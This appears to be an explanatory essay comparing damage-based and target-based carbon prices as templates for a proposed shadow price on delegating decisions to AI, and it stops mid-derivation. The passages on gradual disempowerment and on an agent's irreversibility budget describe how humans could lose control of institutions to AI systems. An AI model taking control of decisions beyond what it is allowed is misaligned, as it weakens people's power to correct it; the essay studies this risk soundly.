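# Carbon prices from damages and from targets as models for pricing the loss of human control over decisions

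## Two ways to price one act's share of a shared harm

Governments put a money value on each tonne of carbon dioxide so that they can count climate change among the costs and benefits of a road, a power station or a tax. One more tonne changes the climate too little for anyone to detect, and no one will ever trace a flood or a failed harvest back to it. An official who judged each tonne by its visible effect would therefore approve every tonne, even though emissions total tens of billions of tonnes a year and warm the planet.

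Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers see a similar harm in their own field. A bank that lets an AI system decide one loan application gives up almost no control. If most institutions do the same with most of their decisions, people may lose control of the institutions they live under. Delegation, meaning letting an AI system make a decision that people would otherwise have made, would then resemble emission, because many harmless acts could together do great harm. Economists have two methods for pricing a single tonne of emissions, and either might in principle be used to price a single delegated decision.

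### What a shadow price is for

A shadow price is a value that analysts put on something with no market price so that they can weigh it in a decision. Nobody has to pay it. For example, a transport ministry can add a sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide when it compares two routes for a bypass. Shadow prices are usually used in appraisal, the official weighing of a policy's or project's costs and benefits before approval.

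*Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (Department of Energy and Climate Change, 2009) argues for an explicit carbon value on the grounds that any decision to go ahead with a project, or not to, already puts an implicit value on carbon. If a ministry rejects an insulation scheme that would cost £50 for each tonne it saved and had no other benefits, it has valued a tonne at less than £50, even if nobody mentioned the climate. If another ministry approves a scheme at £120 a tonne in the same month, the government has paid for the more expensive savings and turned down the cheaper ones. An explicit value exposes that mistake. The Department expected it to make policies more consistent, bring climate effects and the evidence on them fully into each decision, and open the reasoning to scrutiny.

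The same applies to delegation. If a hospital replaces a panel of nurses with an equally good AI system to save £4 a case, it has valued human authority over each case at less than £4. The hospital has used a value without choosing one, and its decision doesn't show whether £4 is too low or too high.

### Damage, abatement and the two carbon budgets

Marginal damage is the harm that one more unit adds to the harm already under way. For carbon, it is called the social cost of carbon. Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007), in *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon*, defined it for the British government as the full global cost of one more unit emitted now, summed over the gas's whole time in the atmosphere and discounted to present value. A social cost of £20 a tonne means that emitting one more tonne lowers society's expected welfare by as much as taking £20 of consumption from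 a representative consumer today.

Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to meet a target, when the cheapest cuts come first. A country might begin with loft insulation and end with new steelworks, so this cost rises as the target tightens. The target-consistent carbon value is the price per tonne at which a country makes enough cuts to meet a fixed target, and it equals the marginal abatement cost at that target. Once the target is set, calculating this value requires no estimate of damage.

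The target is often a carbon budget, a term with two meanings. In British law, it is a cap on national emissions over five years. The government sets these caps three periods ahead, and the first three covered 2008 to 2022. Parliament can change them. In climate science, a carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while staying within a temperature limit. Physics determines that total once somebody has chosen the limit and the acceptable odds of exceeding it, and there is no new allowance every five years. A legal minimum of human control over decisions would be a budget of the British kind. It is much harder to say whether any natural threshold underlies that minimum, as the warming response underlies the carbon caps.

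### When the two prices agree

An invented example shows how the damage-based price and the target-based price relate. A country will emit 6 million tonnes if it does nothing new, and this is its baseline. Cutting the first tonne costs almost nothing, and the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by £10 with each million tonnes cut. The harm from emitting one more tonne is £10 multiplied by the country's emissions in millions of tonnes.

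| Emissions target (million tonnes) | Marginal abatement cost (£ per tonne) | Marginal damage (£ per tonne) | Net gain over doing nothing (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

At a target of 5 million tonnes, cutting another tonne costs £10 and prevents £50 of damage, so the country should cut more. At a target of 1 million, the last tonne cut costs £50 and prevents £10 of damage, so the country should cut less. Price and colleagues gave the general rule that a country should tighten its target while cutting a tonne costs less than the damage it prevents, and loosen it when cutting costs more. Following this rule leads to a target of 3 million tonnes, where the net gain is greatest and both prices are £30.

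The algebra is short. Write *B* for the baseline, *q* for the amount cut, *C*(*q*) for the cost of cutting and *D*(*B* − *q*) for the damage from what remains. The best target makes *C*(*q*) + *D*(*B* − *q*) as small as possible, which requires

*C*′(*q*) = *D*′(*B* − *q*).

The left side is marginal abatement cost and the right side is marginal damage. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, the Department of Energy and Climate Change stated that the two must be equal in every period. If a single trading scheme covered all emissions and its cap were set at the optimal level, the market price of a permit would equal both.

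The choice of price matters when the target differs from the optimum. Suppose the country in the table adopts a target of 2 million tonnes, perhaps because its legislators fear a catastrophe that the damage estimate leaves out. Officials who appraise projects at the £20 damage figure will approve only cuts that cost up to £20 a tonne, which will bring emissions down to 4 million tonnes, twice the target. To reach the target, they would have to use a value of £40. Price and colleagues describe an equivalent case for the atmosphere, in which a government aims at 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases but uses the social cost of carbon for that path, and so contributes to a concentration somewhere above 550.

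The Department of Energy and Climate Change gave three reasons why the two prices differ in practice. First, no trading scheme covers the whole economy, so there is no single market price to observe. Second, estimates of abatement cost are uncertain, and estimates of damage are very uncertain. Published figures for the social cost of carbon ranged from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide), which is too wide a range to identify an optimal target with confidence. Third, targets are political. They reflect ethical judgements and bargaining between countries over who should cut how much, so each country ends up with its own abatement cost.

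McKinsey figures cited by Price and colleagues suggest how much a national carbon price can differ from a global one. With efficient action everywhere, a price of €40 a tonne in 2030 would keep the world on course for 450 parts per million. Meeting nearly all of Britain's own 2020 target through domestic cuts would require a price of €60 to €90. The comparison is loose because the dates and goals differ.

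Price and colleagues also described a difficulty for any single actor in a shared problem. The damage from a tonne emitted in Britain depends on what everyone else emits, and Britain accounted for about 2 per cent of the world total. They used estimates from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, which put the social cost of carbon in 2000 at about £53 a tonne if the world carried on as before and £19 if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised at 550 parts per million. To calculate a damage-based price, a British official therefore first had to guess other countries' climate policies. In 2009 the government switched to appraising individual policies with target-consistent carbon values, and used the evidence on damage only to set the targets.

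### The gradual disempowerment argument

Older accounts of AI catastrophe usually describe a very capable system suddenly outmanoeuvring people and seizing control. Some newer accounts involve no such event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques these newer accounts, attributes the concept of "gradual disempowerment" to Kulveit and colleagues (2025).

The argument begins with AI systems becoming cheaper or better than people at one task after another, including economic work, decision making, artistic creation and even companionship. Handing over a task benefits whoever does it. A firm that refuses pays more for the same work and falls behind rivals that hand it over, so competition creates the pressure even if AI systems never conspire.

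The harm arises as institutions come to depend less on people. States and companies have served people partly because they needed them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers, who might quit. People who can withhold something an institution needs have leverage, even where their formal rights are weak. That leverage shrinks as the need for people declines, though elections and shareholder meetings may go on as before. A loss in one part of society can then spread to another, for example when those who own the automated part of the economy use their wealth to shape the laws.

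On this account, human decision authority shrinks. This authority is people's real power to decide a matter or overturn the decision, which is different from formal sign-off. A caseworker who signs off on 400 machine recommendations a day, with no time to read them, decides very few of those cases.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. If it does not, the last and most damaging handovers may never happen, and each early one matters less. The social cost of carbon was so hard to determine because it depends on the future path in the same way.

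*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that an aligned system, one whose aims match theirs, could handle hard problems better and even increase their effective control. Refusing to delegate could then be the grave mistake. This is a serious point for anyone setting a price, because it puts the price's sign in doubt as well as its size. The published range for carbon started at zero, but a price on delegation could be negative in some domains. The reply also asks why society could not deal with the problems as they emerge. Perhaps it could, and a harm that people can undo deserves a lower price than one they cannot. But the harm here is a loss of the power to correct institutions, so society may become less able to fix the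 problems as the harm grows.

### A proposal without a precedent

Carbon prices are official practice. The British government had guidance on valuing greenhouse gases in appraisal by 2002 and has revised its method more than once since. A delegation price, meaning a shadow price on delegating one decision, is still a proposal to be tested. Its two versions mirror the carbon prices. One would start from the expected damage of delegating one more decision. The other would start from a floor, a minimum amount of human decision authority that people must keep in a given domain, measured in a unit yet to be settled. In the second version, retention cost, the extra cost of keeping one decision with people when an AI system could take it, would correspond to abatement cost. People would keep the decisions with the lowest retention costs, and the price would be the retention cost of the last decision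 needed to meet the floor.

A search of work published up to October 2026 found no proposal for either version. Several papers come near, and the nearest on price is about lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector of *N* competing firms that can replace workers with AI, task by task. A displaced worker loses a wage *w* and recovers a fraction *η* of it through new work or transfers. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's goods, so each automated task removes demand of

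*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost demand, and its rivals bear the rest. The paper's proposed remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an act does to others, here *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per task. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.5 for *λ* and 0.3 for *η*, the lost demand is 35 per cent of the wage. If AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, firms in a market with very many competitors automate at twice the rate that would be best for them collectively.

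This tax is a damage-based price on a single act, which is the right form, but it would be a poor substitute for a delegation price. A monopolist would owe no tax because it bears the whole loss of demand, yet it could take decisions away from people as thoroughly as a hundred competing firms.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) prices something closer to control. When people let AI do their thinking, they lose practice, and society loses some of its capacity to check what AI systems produce. Everyone relies on that capacity, but each person counts only the private value of their own skill. In the model, the uncounted harm per unit of forgone practice is *μ*ᴾ − *μ*ᴰ, the gap between how much a social planner and individuals would value cognitive capital. Being able to check a decision differs from having the power to overturn it, though that power is worth little to people who can't check the decision.

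One obstacle to taking the damage-based approach further is that the harm from losing control is hard to estimate. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) place loss of control among catastrophic risks and call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". They mean AI systems turning on humanity. The harm from a gradual loss of control is hardly easier to estimate, since there is no single event to assign a probability to.

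Other papers propose limits on quantity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would put an annual cap on the computation that companies use to run AI models for consumers, with tradable allowances under it. Trading would put a price on computation, with the aim of improving efficiency. That price might not track the loss of human control, because a single consequential ruling may take less computation than a short video. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) budgets something closer to authority. Its "Irreversibility Budget" for military AI agents scores each action from 0 to 1 by how hard its consequences are to undo, and adds up the scores as the agent works. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask a human for fresh authorisation. The limit applies to one agent on one mission and puts no price on the actions below it. A floor on human control would have to cover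 a whole domain, where thousands of separate organisations delegate decisions at once and no commander keeps a running total.

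## Deriving a carbon price from modelled damages

Nobody can observe the damage from a single tonne of carbon dioxide, so economists calculate it by running a model of the climate and the economy twice. The second run is identical except for one extra tonne of emissions. The social cost of carbon is the sum of the extra damage in each year of the second run, discounted back to the year of emission.

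### From one tonne to a price

Economists call these models integrated assessment models. To use one, they first choose an emissions path, which is a projection of world emissions for each year of the next century or two. The path depends on assumptions about population, economic growth and climate policy. They then add one tonne in the year they want to price. The climate part of the model works out how much of the extra gas stays in the air each year and how much it warms the planet. A damage function, an equation that links warming to economic loss, turns each year's extra warming into money. Finally, the economists discount each year's loss, counting it for less the further off it is, and add up the results:

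*SCC* = Σ (*D*ₜ⁺ − *D*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*.

Here *D*ₜ is the world's damage in year *t* on the original path, *D*ₜ⁺ is the damage with the extra tonne, *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the last year in the model.

The discount rate has a large effect on the carbon price. Suppose a tonne does £1 of harm a year for 200 years, starting next year. Without discounting, the total is £200. At a rate of 2 per cent, the harm is worth about £49 today, and at 5 per cent it is worth about £20. More than half of that gap comes from harm after the fiftieth year, which makes up almost £18 of the £49 but less than £2 of the £20.

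Economists usually build the rate from two parts. In the version that Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, sets out, and leaving risk aside, the formula is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

The first part, *δ*, is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. In the second part, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *η* measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With *δ* at 1 per cent, *η* at 2 and growth at 2 per cent, the rate is 5 per cent. With *δ* at zero, *η* at 1 and the same growth, it is 2 per cent. The £49 and the £20 can therefore both follow from the same forecast of the climate and the economy. The Stern Review argued for a *δ* close to zero, on the grounds that it is wrong to count people for less because of when they are born. It kept *δ* above zero only to allow for the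 small chance that humanity will no longer exist.

### Britain's values of 2002 and 2007

In 2002 the British government's economists recommended a social cost of £70 per tonne of carbon, within a range of £35 to £140. *The Social Costs of Carbon (SCC) Review* (Watkiss, Anthoff and colleagues, 2005) looked at how departments had used this figure, which counts only the mass of the carbon in carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains 12/44 of a tonne of carbon, because a carbon atom has a mass of 12 and a carbon dioxide molecule has a mass of 44. The recommended figure is therefore about £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the range is about £9.50 to £38.

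A minister's answer in Hansard's *Energy efficiency*, part of the official record of Parliament, describes a government plan to save 12.1 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2010. At £70 a tonne, the avoided damage comes to about £850 million a year, or between about £420 million and £1.7 billion across the official range. Watkiss and colleagues found that some departments used only the central value, some used the whole range and some used one end of it. Several officials they interviewed worried that a range lets people emphasise whichever figure suits them.

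In 2007 Price and colleagues introduced a new shadow price of £25.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights other greenhouse gases by how strongly they warm the planet, so a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes. The price rose by 2 per cent a year above inflation, to about £33 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and £60 for one emitted in 2050. A later tonne costs more because it is emitted closer to the time of the worst damage, so economists discount that damage less. It also joins a higher concentration of gas, at which they expected extra warming to do more harm, and it affects richer people, who would pay more to avoid the harm.

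The rise from £19 to £25.50 comes from inflation and the yearly increase, not from a higher estimate of the damage. For a tonne emitted in 2000, in 2000 prices, the old value was about £19.10 and the new one £18.60.

Other choices had nothing to do with the climate. Price and colleagues converted the Stern Review's figure of $30 a tonne to £19 using a long-run exchange rate, whereas the rate implicit in the Review would have given £23. The £4 difference is about as large as the upward allowance in their official range, which ran from 10 per cent below the central value to 20 per cent above it. They chose a narrow range partly because the earlier wide one had hindered decisions, and argued that the underlying figure already accounted for some of the uncertainty. The range was still far narrower than the spread of published estimates.

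The 2007 method also used two discount rates. An official valuing a tonne saved in 2020 would start from £33, a figure based on the Stern Review's low rate for climate damage. The official would then discount it to the present at the Treasury's standard 3.5 per cent. Price and colleagues defended this by distinguishing the decision to avoid dangerous climate change, which affects the whole economy, from a single project, which hardly changes it.

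### Why the estimates spread so widely

The published range of zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon came from a modelling study that ran alongside the review by Watkiss and colleagues. The researchers concluded that they could not give a central figure or an upper limit, and offered only a lower benchmark of £35 per tonne of carbon for a world committed to reducing the threat of dangerous climate change.

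Much of this spread comes from ethical choices, which more climate data can't settle, such as the discount rate and equity weighting. Equity weighting means counting a pound lost by a poor person for more than a pound lost by a rich one. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, a loss to someone on a tenth of the average income counts ten times as much. The results can differ widely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the 2002 British value as $105 per tonne of carbon. It also reports that the economist David Pearce thought 3 per cent a reasonable discount rate and put the probable cost at $4 to $9 per tonne.

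The damage function is another cause. A common form is *D* = *aT*ⁿ, where *T* is warming, *a* sets the scale and *n* controls how steeply damage rises. Economists have little evidence for choosing *n*. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, observes that few studies of climate impacts cover warming above 2.5°C. Suppose everyone agrees that 2°C of warming costs 1 per cent of world income.

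| Exponent *n* | Loss at 2°C (% of income) | Loss at 4°C (% of income) | Loss at 6°C (% of income) | Extra loss per further degree, at 4°C (% of income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 6 |

All four equations fit the evidence at 2°C. The social cost of carbon depends on the last column, which shows the damage from a little more warming. At 4°C, that damage is twelve times as large with an exponent of 3 as with an exponent of 1.

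PAGE2002, the model behind the Stern Review and so behind the 2007 British price, draws the exponent in its damage function at random from between 1 and 3, with 1.3 the most likely value. It draws its other uncertain quantities in the same way, and the modellers average the results of many runs. This is better than picking a single value, but the Department of Energy and Climate Change pointed out that random draws seldom combine several extreme values, so the average may give too little weight to the worst cases. The Department also judged the evidence for using an exponent of 2 rather than 3 in damage functions to be weak.

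Models leave out some harms. Watkiss and colleagues found that very few studies counted extreme weather or any damage to things without a market price. None counted catastrophic events or socially contingent effects, which are knock-on harms such as mass migration from flooded countries. The published figures therefore covered only an unknown share of the full cost. The Department of Energy and Climate Change added that models often treat damage as a loss of one year's income. A storm that destroys a port, however, lowers income for many years.

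Finally, the price depends on the emissions path to which the modellers add the tonne. That is why the Stern Review's £53 a tonne, for a world that carried on as before, fell to £19 on a path to 550 parts per million of greenhouse gases. On a path to 450 it was £16. Two effects pull in opposite directions here. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne causes less warming, because temperature follows the logarithm of the concentration. But each extra degree does more harm, provided the exponent is above 1. Under the damage equation above, the extra damage from a small rise in the concentration *C* is proportional to

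*T*ⁿ⁻¹ / *C*.

The Department of Energy and Climate Change quoted best estimates of eventual warming of 2.1°C at 450 parts per million and 4.3°C at 750. On these estimates, before discounting, moving from the lower concentration to the higher one cuts the extra damage by about a quarter if *n* is 1.3, raises it by about a quarter if *n* is 2, and multiplies it by two and a half if *n* is 3. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and the Department noted that in some models the extra damage does not depend on the path. The Stern Review's result also relied on its discounting. On a path with high emissions, damage slows economic growth, which lowers the discount rate and makes later damage count for more.

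It is awkward to use the damage-based price to choose an emissions target, because economists need an emissions path before they can calculate the price. They can solve for both at once in a model, as with the invented country whose two prices met at £30, but officials cannot do this for the real world. Simon Dietz, an economist who reviewed the British proposal, wrote in *Review comments* (2007) that officials had an "unavoidable need" to make assumptions about policy at home and abroad. Price and colleagues assumed a path to 550 parts per million, the top of the range that the Stern Review recommended, because this gave a higher price and so made it less likely that Britain would do too little.

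### Weitzman, Nordhaus and catastrophic tails

PAGE2002 averages over possible outcomes, and a few very bad ones can dominate an average. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that this may be true of climate change.

Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range was 2°C to 4.5°C. From 22 pooled studies, he inferred about a 5 per cent chance that it was above 7°C and a 1 per cent chance that it was above 10°C. He then added the effect of greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and boggy soils. Climate sensitivity in degrees is 1.2/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming, and these releases add about 0.067 to *f*. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to nearly 23°C. His rounded results, which he called "unbelievably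 crude ballpark estimates", were a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, over two centuries or so, if governments tighten their policies only gradually.

His main argument, which doesn't depend on those figures, concerns how fast the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. It falls very fast in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, but slowly enough in a fat-tailed one for extreme outcomes to matter. The bell curve's thin tails apply only when its spread is known. Someone who has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations should use Student's *t*, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem, because disasters are rare and the data contain few of them.

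Poverty makes this worse, because an extra pound is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls to a fraction *c* of its present level, the value of an extra pound rises by a factor of *c*^−*η*. Suppose *η* is 2 and, to use invented probabilities, consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth of its present level, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth and a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth. An extra pound would be worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as much as it is now in the three cases. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives contributions of 0.1, 1 and 10 to the expected value of an extra pound. The least likely disaster contributes the most, and on the same pattern a still worse one would contribute more.

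Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions, this expected value has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". To get a finite answer, an economist has to assume some lowest possible level of consumption. Weitzman derived one by extending the value people place on avoiding death to the survival of civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per head, the lowest level is about 1 per cent of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 per cent, and the expected value is higher. Nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation. A modeller who leaves out outcomes beyond some point because they seem too speculative may therefore be determining the carbon price by choosing that point.

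William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the argument in his 2010 paper. He objected that the usual welfare equation has absurd consequences when consumption can fall to zero. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact. This objection counts against the version of the theorem with no lower limit on consumption, though Weitzman had already avoided an infinite result by setting such a limit.

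Nordhaus also argued that climate sensitivity has a ceiling. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records, he calculated that it could not be much above 12°C, a bound he called "uncomfortably high". Weitzman had anticipated a physical limit of this kind in his 2009 paper. He wrote that even if warming has a ceiling, economists know so little about the damage at very high temperatures that the possible loss remains practically unlimited.

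His evidence on economic collapse bears more directly on the theorem. He examined falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found falls of more than half in about 1 per cent of country-years. In his summary figure, a collapse that leaves a tenth as much output per head is about a thousand times less likely. If the three invented disasters above followed that pattern, their contributions would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the sum would be finite. Among the worst cases, with falls of more than 70 per cent, the same step makes a collapse only about 230 times less likely, so the sum is still finite but the extremes count for more. These were national collapses, during which most other countries could still trade and send help, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects the whole world at once.

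Nordhaus's remaining objection concerns policy, and it matters most for a price per tonne. The social cost of carbon is a difference between two model runs. A catastrophe that is equally likely in both runs cancels out, however terrible it is, so it affects the price only if one more tonne changes its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1,000 trillion and each tonne raises its probability by 1 in 100 trillion. The catastrophe then adds £10 to the price of a tonne. If the loss were ten times as large, it would add £100. Both inputs are guesses, and a plausible change in either could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Nordhaus gives good reasons to doubt that the price is infinite, but he does not show that it is reliable. He accepted that extreme events are sometimes very important, and he included asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the others that deserve attention.

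### The United States since 2008

Britain stopped using damage estimates to appraise individual policies in 2009, but American agencies kept using them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), federal agencies had used damage-based values in their analyses of proposed actions since 2008.

Evans, Knoedler-Thoma and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon values literature review*, a study for the British government, found that the range of mainstream estimates had not narrowed over this period and might have widened. Modellers had paid more attention to severe impacts and to tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly. This work, combined with a precautionary approach to those risks, had produced several large estimates, which other economists disputed. Economists still disagreed about discounting. Under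 President Biden, the American figure reached $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, well above the British price of 2007 even after adjusting for inflation.

The Trump administration then abandoned that figure. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the government's working group on the social cost of carbon. On 5 May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply the order. In his memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), he repeated the order's claim that calculations of the social cost have "a poor basis in empirical science". He revoked the $190 value and told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using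 social cost of carbon*. Clark predicted that such cases would be "few to none", according to Argus Media, which quoted the memo. Where the law does require an estimate, agencies must do the minimum and count only damage within the United States, unless the law demands more. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still listed the memo in July 2026.

The memo's stated reason for leaving out the figure is that the uncertainties are "too great". They are large, but if an appraisal gives emissions no other weight, omitting their cost has the same effect as pricing them at zero, the bottom of the published range. The restriction to domestic damage would also lower any estimate the law still requires. If a tenth of the damage fell within the United States, for example, a global cost of $190 would become a domestic price of $19. If every country did the same, none would count the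 harm its emissions do abroad.

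## Deriving a carbon price from a fixed target

To derive a carbon price from a target, officials need a limit on emissions, a forecast of emissions without new action, and a list of possible cuts with the cost of each. The British government has used this method since 2009. A delegation price derived from a floor would need equivalent inputs, so it matters where the British figures came from and how much the price changed when one of them did.

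### From 2°C to an 80 per cent cut

The long-term target came from the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government on carbon budgets. In its first report, of December 2008, the Committee derived the target from limits on warming. According to the Department of Energy and Climate Change, it wanted the central estimate of warming in 2100, which the world has an even chance of exceeding, to stay as close as possible to 2°C above the pre-industrial level. It also wanted the chance of reaching 4°C to stay below 1 per cent. The Committee believed that warming beyond 4°C might be catastrophic in ways that nobody could value, so it limited the probability of such warming instead of putting a price on the damage.

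The Committee then looked for paths of world emissions that met both conditions. On those paths, emissions fell to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes in 2050, at most half their level when the Committee was writing, and to between 8 and 10 billion by the end of the century. The chance of staying below 2°C in 2100 depended heavily on when emissions peaked. It was 37 to 44 per cent if they peaked in 2016 and then fell by 3 to 4 per cent a year, but 17 per cent if they peaked in 2028 and then fell by 3 per cent a year.

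The Committee had to assume a way of dividing the effort between countries, because climate models cannot determine Britain's share of the 2050 total. Its assumption gave a British cut of 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, and Parliament put that figure into the Climate Change Act. The figure would have been different under a different assumption, even with the same science.

For 2020, the European Union set the binding figures. It divided its own target among its members and required Britain to cut emissions outside the EU's trading scheme by 16 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Britain's first three carbon budgets mirrored its European obligations. The limit behind the 2020 carbon price therefore came directly from a bargain between governments, and only indirectly from the Committee's temperature goals.

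### The gap in 2020

The trading scheme covered power stations and energy-intensive industry. Outside it lay most transport, the heating of buildings, farming, waste and smaller industry. For these sectors, the Department of Energy and Climate Change had a limit of 310.4 million tonnes in 2020 and a baseline of 352.9 million. The gap was the amount that Britain had to cut:

*G* = 352.9 − 310.4 = 42.5 million tonnes.

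Choosing a baseline meant deciding which policies to include, as well as forecasting. The government's latest projections assumed the success of policies that officials were about to judge with the new price. The Department therefore went back to an earlier projection that excluded policies from the 2007 Energy White Paper onwards, and updated its fuel prices. If analysts leave a policy in the baseline, they must remove its effects from the list of possible emissions cuts. Otherwise they count the same tonnes twice and the price comes out too low.

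The size of the gap also depended on what counted as a cut. European rules let Britain pay for cuts in other countries and claim credit for up to 11.2 million tonnes a year, which would have reduced the gap at home to 31.3 million. The government had decided to aim to meet its first three budgets without such credits in these sectors. Excluding them made the British price higher, even though a tonne cut abroad helps the climate just as much.

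The gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can cause a proportionally larger error in the gap. If the baseline were 1 per cent too low, the gap would be understated by 3.5 million tonnes, or 8 per cent.

### Ranking the cuts by cost

A marginal abatement cost curve charts the possible cuts in order of cost, and analysts work along it until the cuts fill the gap. The following example shows how to read the curve, using an invented country with a gap of 10 million tonnes.

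| Measure | Possible cut (million tonnes) | Cost (£ per tonne) | Running total (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft insulation | 4 | −20 | 4 |
| More efficient lorries | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Electric vans | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| Heat pumps in old houses | 4 | 110 | 16 |

Insulation has a negative cost because it saves more in fuel than it costs to install. The country uses all of the insulation, all of the lorries and 3 million tonnes' worth of electric vans. The last tonne costs £60, so the carbon price is £60, even though the average tonne costs only £14.50. If the lorries turn out to be impossible, insulation and vans together provide only 9 million tonnes, so the country also needs some heat pumps and the price rises to £110.

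The Department of Energy and Climate Change took its curve from the Committee, which had estimated the cost and feasible size of cuts across the whole economy. Each entry on the curve was a physical change, such as insulating a house or buying a different car. A curve made of government policies would have better reflected the cost of getting people to act, but officials would then have derived the price from the same policies they meant to judge with it. The Department kept the physical changes and, in some scenarios, added a small allowance for the cost of running policies, based on a McKinsey estimate of up to €5 a tonne.

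Side effects could move a measure far along the curve. Burning biomass, such as wood, to heat homes that lack mains gas would save a tonne of emissions for about £56. But the smoke harms people's health, and government economists put the cost of this air pollution at about £53 per tonne saved. This raised the full cost to about £109, moving the measure from just below the eventual carbon price to far above it.

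### Six scenarios and one price

The Department of Energy and Climate Change read off the cost of the last tonne under six sets of assumptions, the last three of which included policy costs and air pollution.

| Assumptions | Price in 2020 (£ per tonne) |
|---|---|
| 1. The Committee's full list of feasible cuts | 49 |
| 2. The same list without changes in driver behaviour | 63 |
| 3. The Committee's list, but with waste as the only source of cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide | 63 |
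| 4. A cautious government estimate for transport, with new cars emitting 115 grams per kilometre | 92 |
| 5. A government estimate for transport, with new cars emitting 95 grams per kilometre | 63 |
| 6. As in 5, with measures to stop people driving more when their cars use less fuel | 33 |

It adopted a central price of £60, with a range of £30 to £90. The mean of the six results is £60.50, but they share most of their data, so they are not independent estimates of one quantity. Nobody assigned probabilities to them.

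The rise from £49 to £63 shows how sensitive the price was to small changes in the tonnes to be cut. The Committee had counted on saving 4.2 million tonnes a year through changes such as lessons in fuel-efficient driving. It had not costed these measures, and the first scenario placed them on the curve at zero cost. Government analysts doubted that drivers would respond so well or keep up the new habits. Without these measures, Britain had to find another 4.2 million tonnes further along the curve. This was only about 10 per cent of the gap, but it raised the price by 29 per cent. A baseline just 1.2 per cent higher would have had the same effect.

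The difference between £63 and £33 came from the rebound effect. People whose cars use less fuel tend to drive further, which cancels part of the saving. If the government could prevent this, for example by making driving more expensive, the same cars would reduce emissions more and Britain would not need the costlier cuts. So the carbon price depended on whether ministers would adopt a separate transport policy.

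Further runs in an annex gave prices outside the official range. The Committee had advised the government not to rely on cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide, because the measurements were poor and policies for farming hardly existed. Removing all those cuts from the fifth scenario raised the price from £63 to £111. The Department kept the cuts in, arguing that a carbon price ought to encourage officials to develop policies for the cheapest ones. That is a fair argument about incentives, but the cuts might still not arrive by 2020, and £60 would then be much too low.

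### The price as a multiplier

The calculation solves a cost-minimisation problem. Let *qᵢ* be the number of tonnes cut by measure *i* and *Cᵢ*(*qᵢ*) the cost of cutting them. The country wants the lowest total cost for which the cuts add up to at least the gap *G*. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the cost, with a multiplier *λ*:

*L* = Σ *Cᵢ*(*qᵢ*) + *λ*(*G* − Σ *qᵢ*).

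At the cheapest solution, every measure that the country uses in part satisfies

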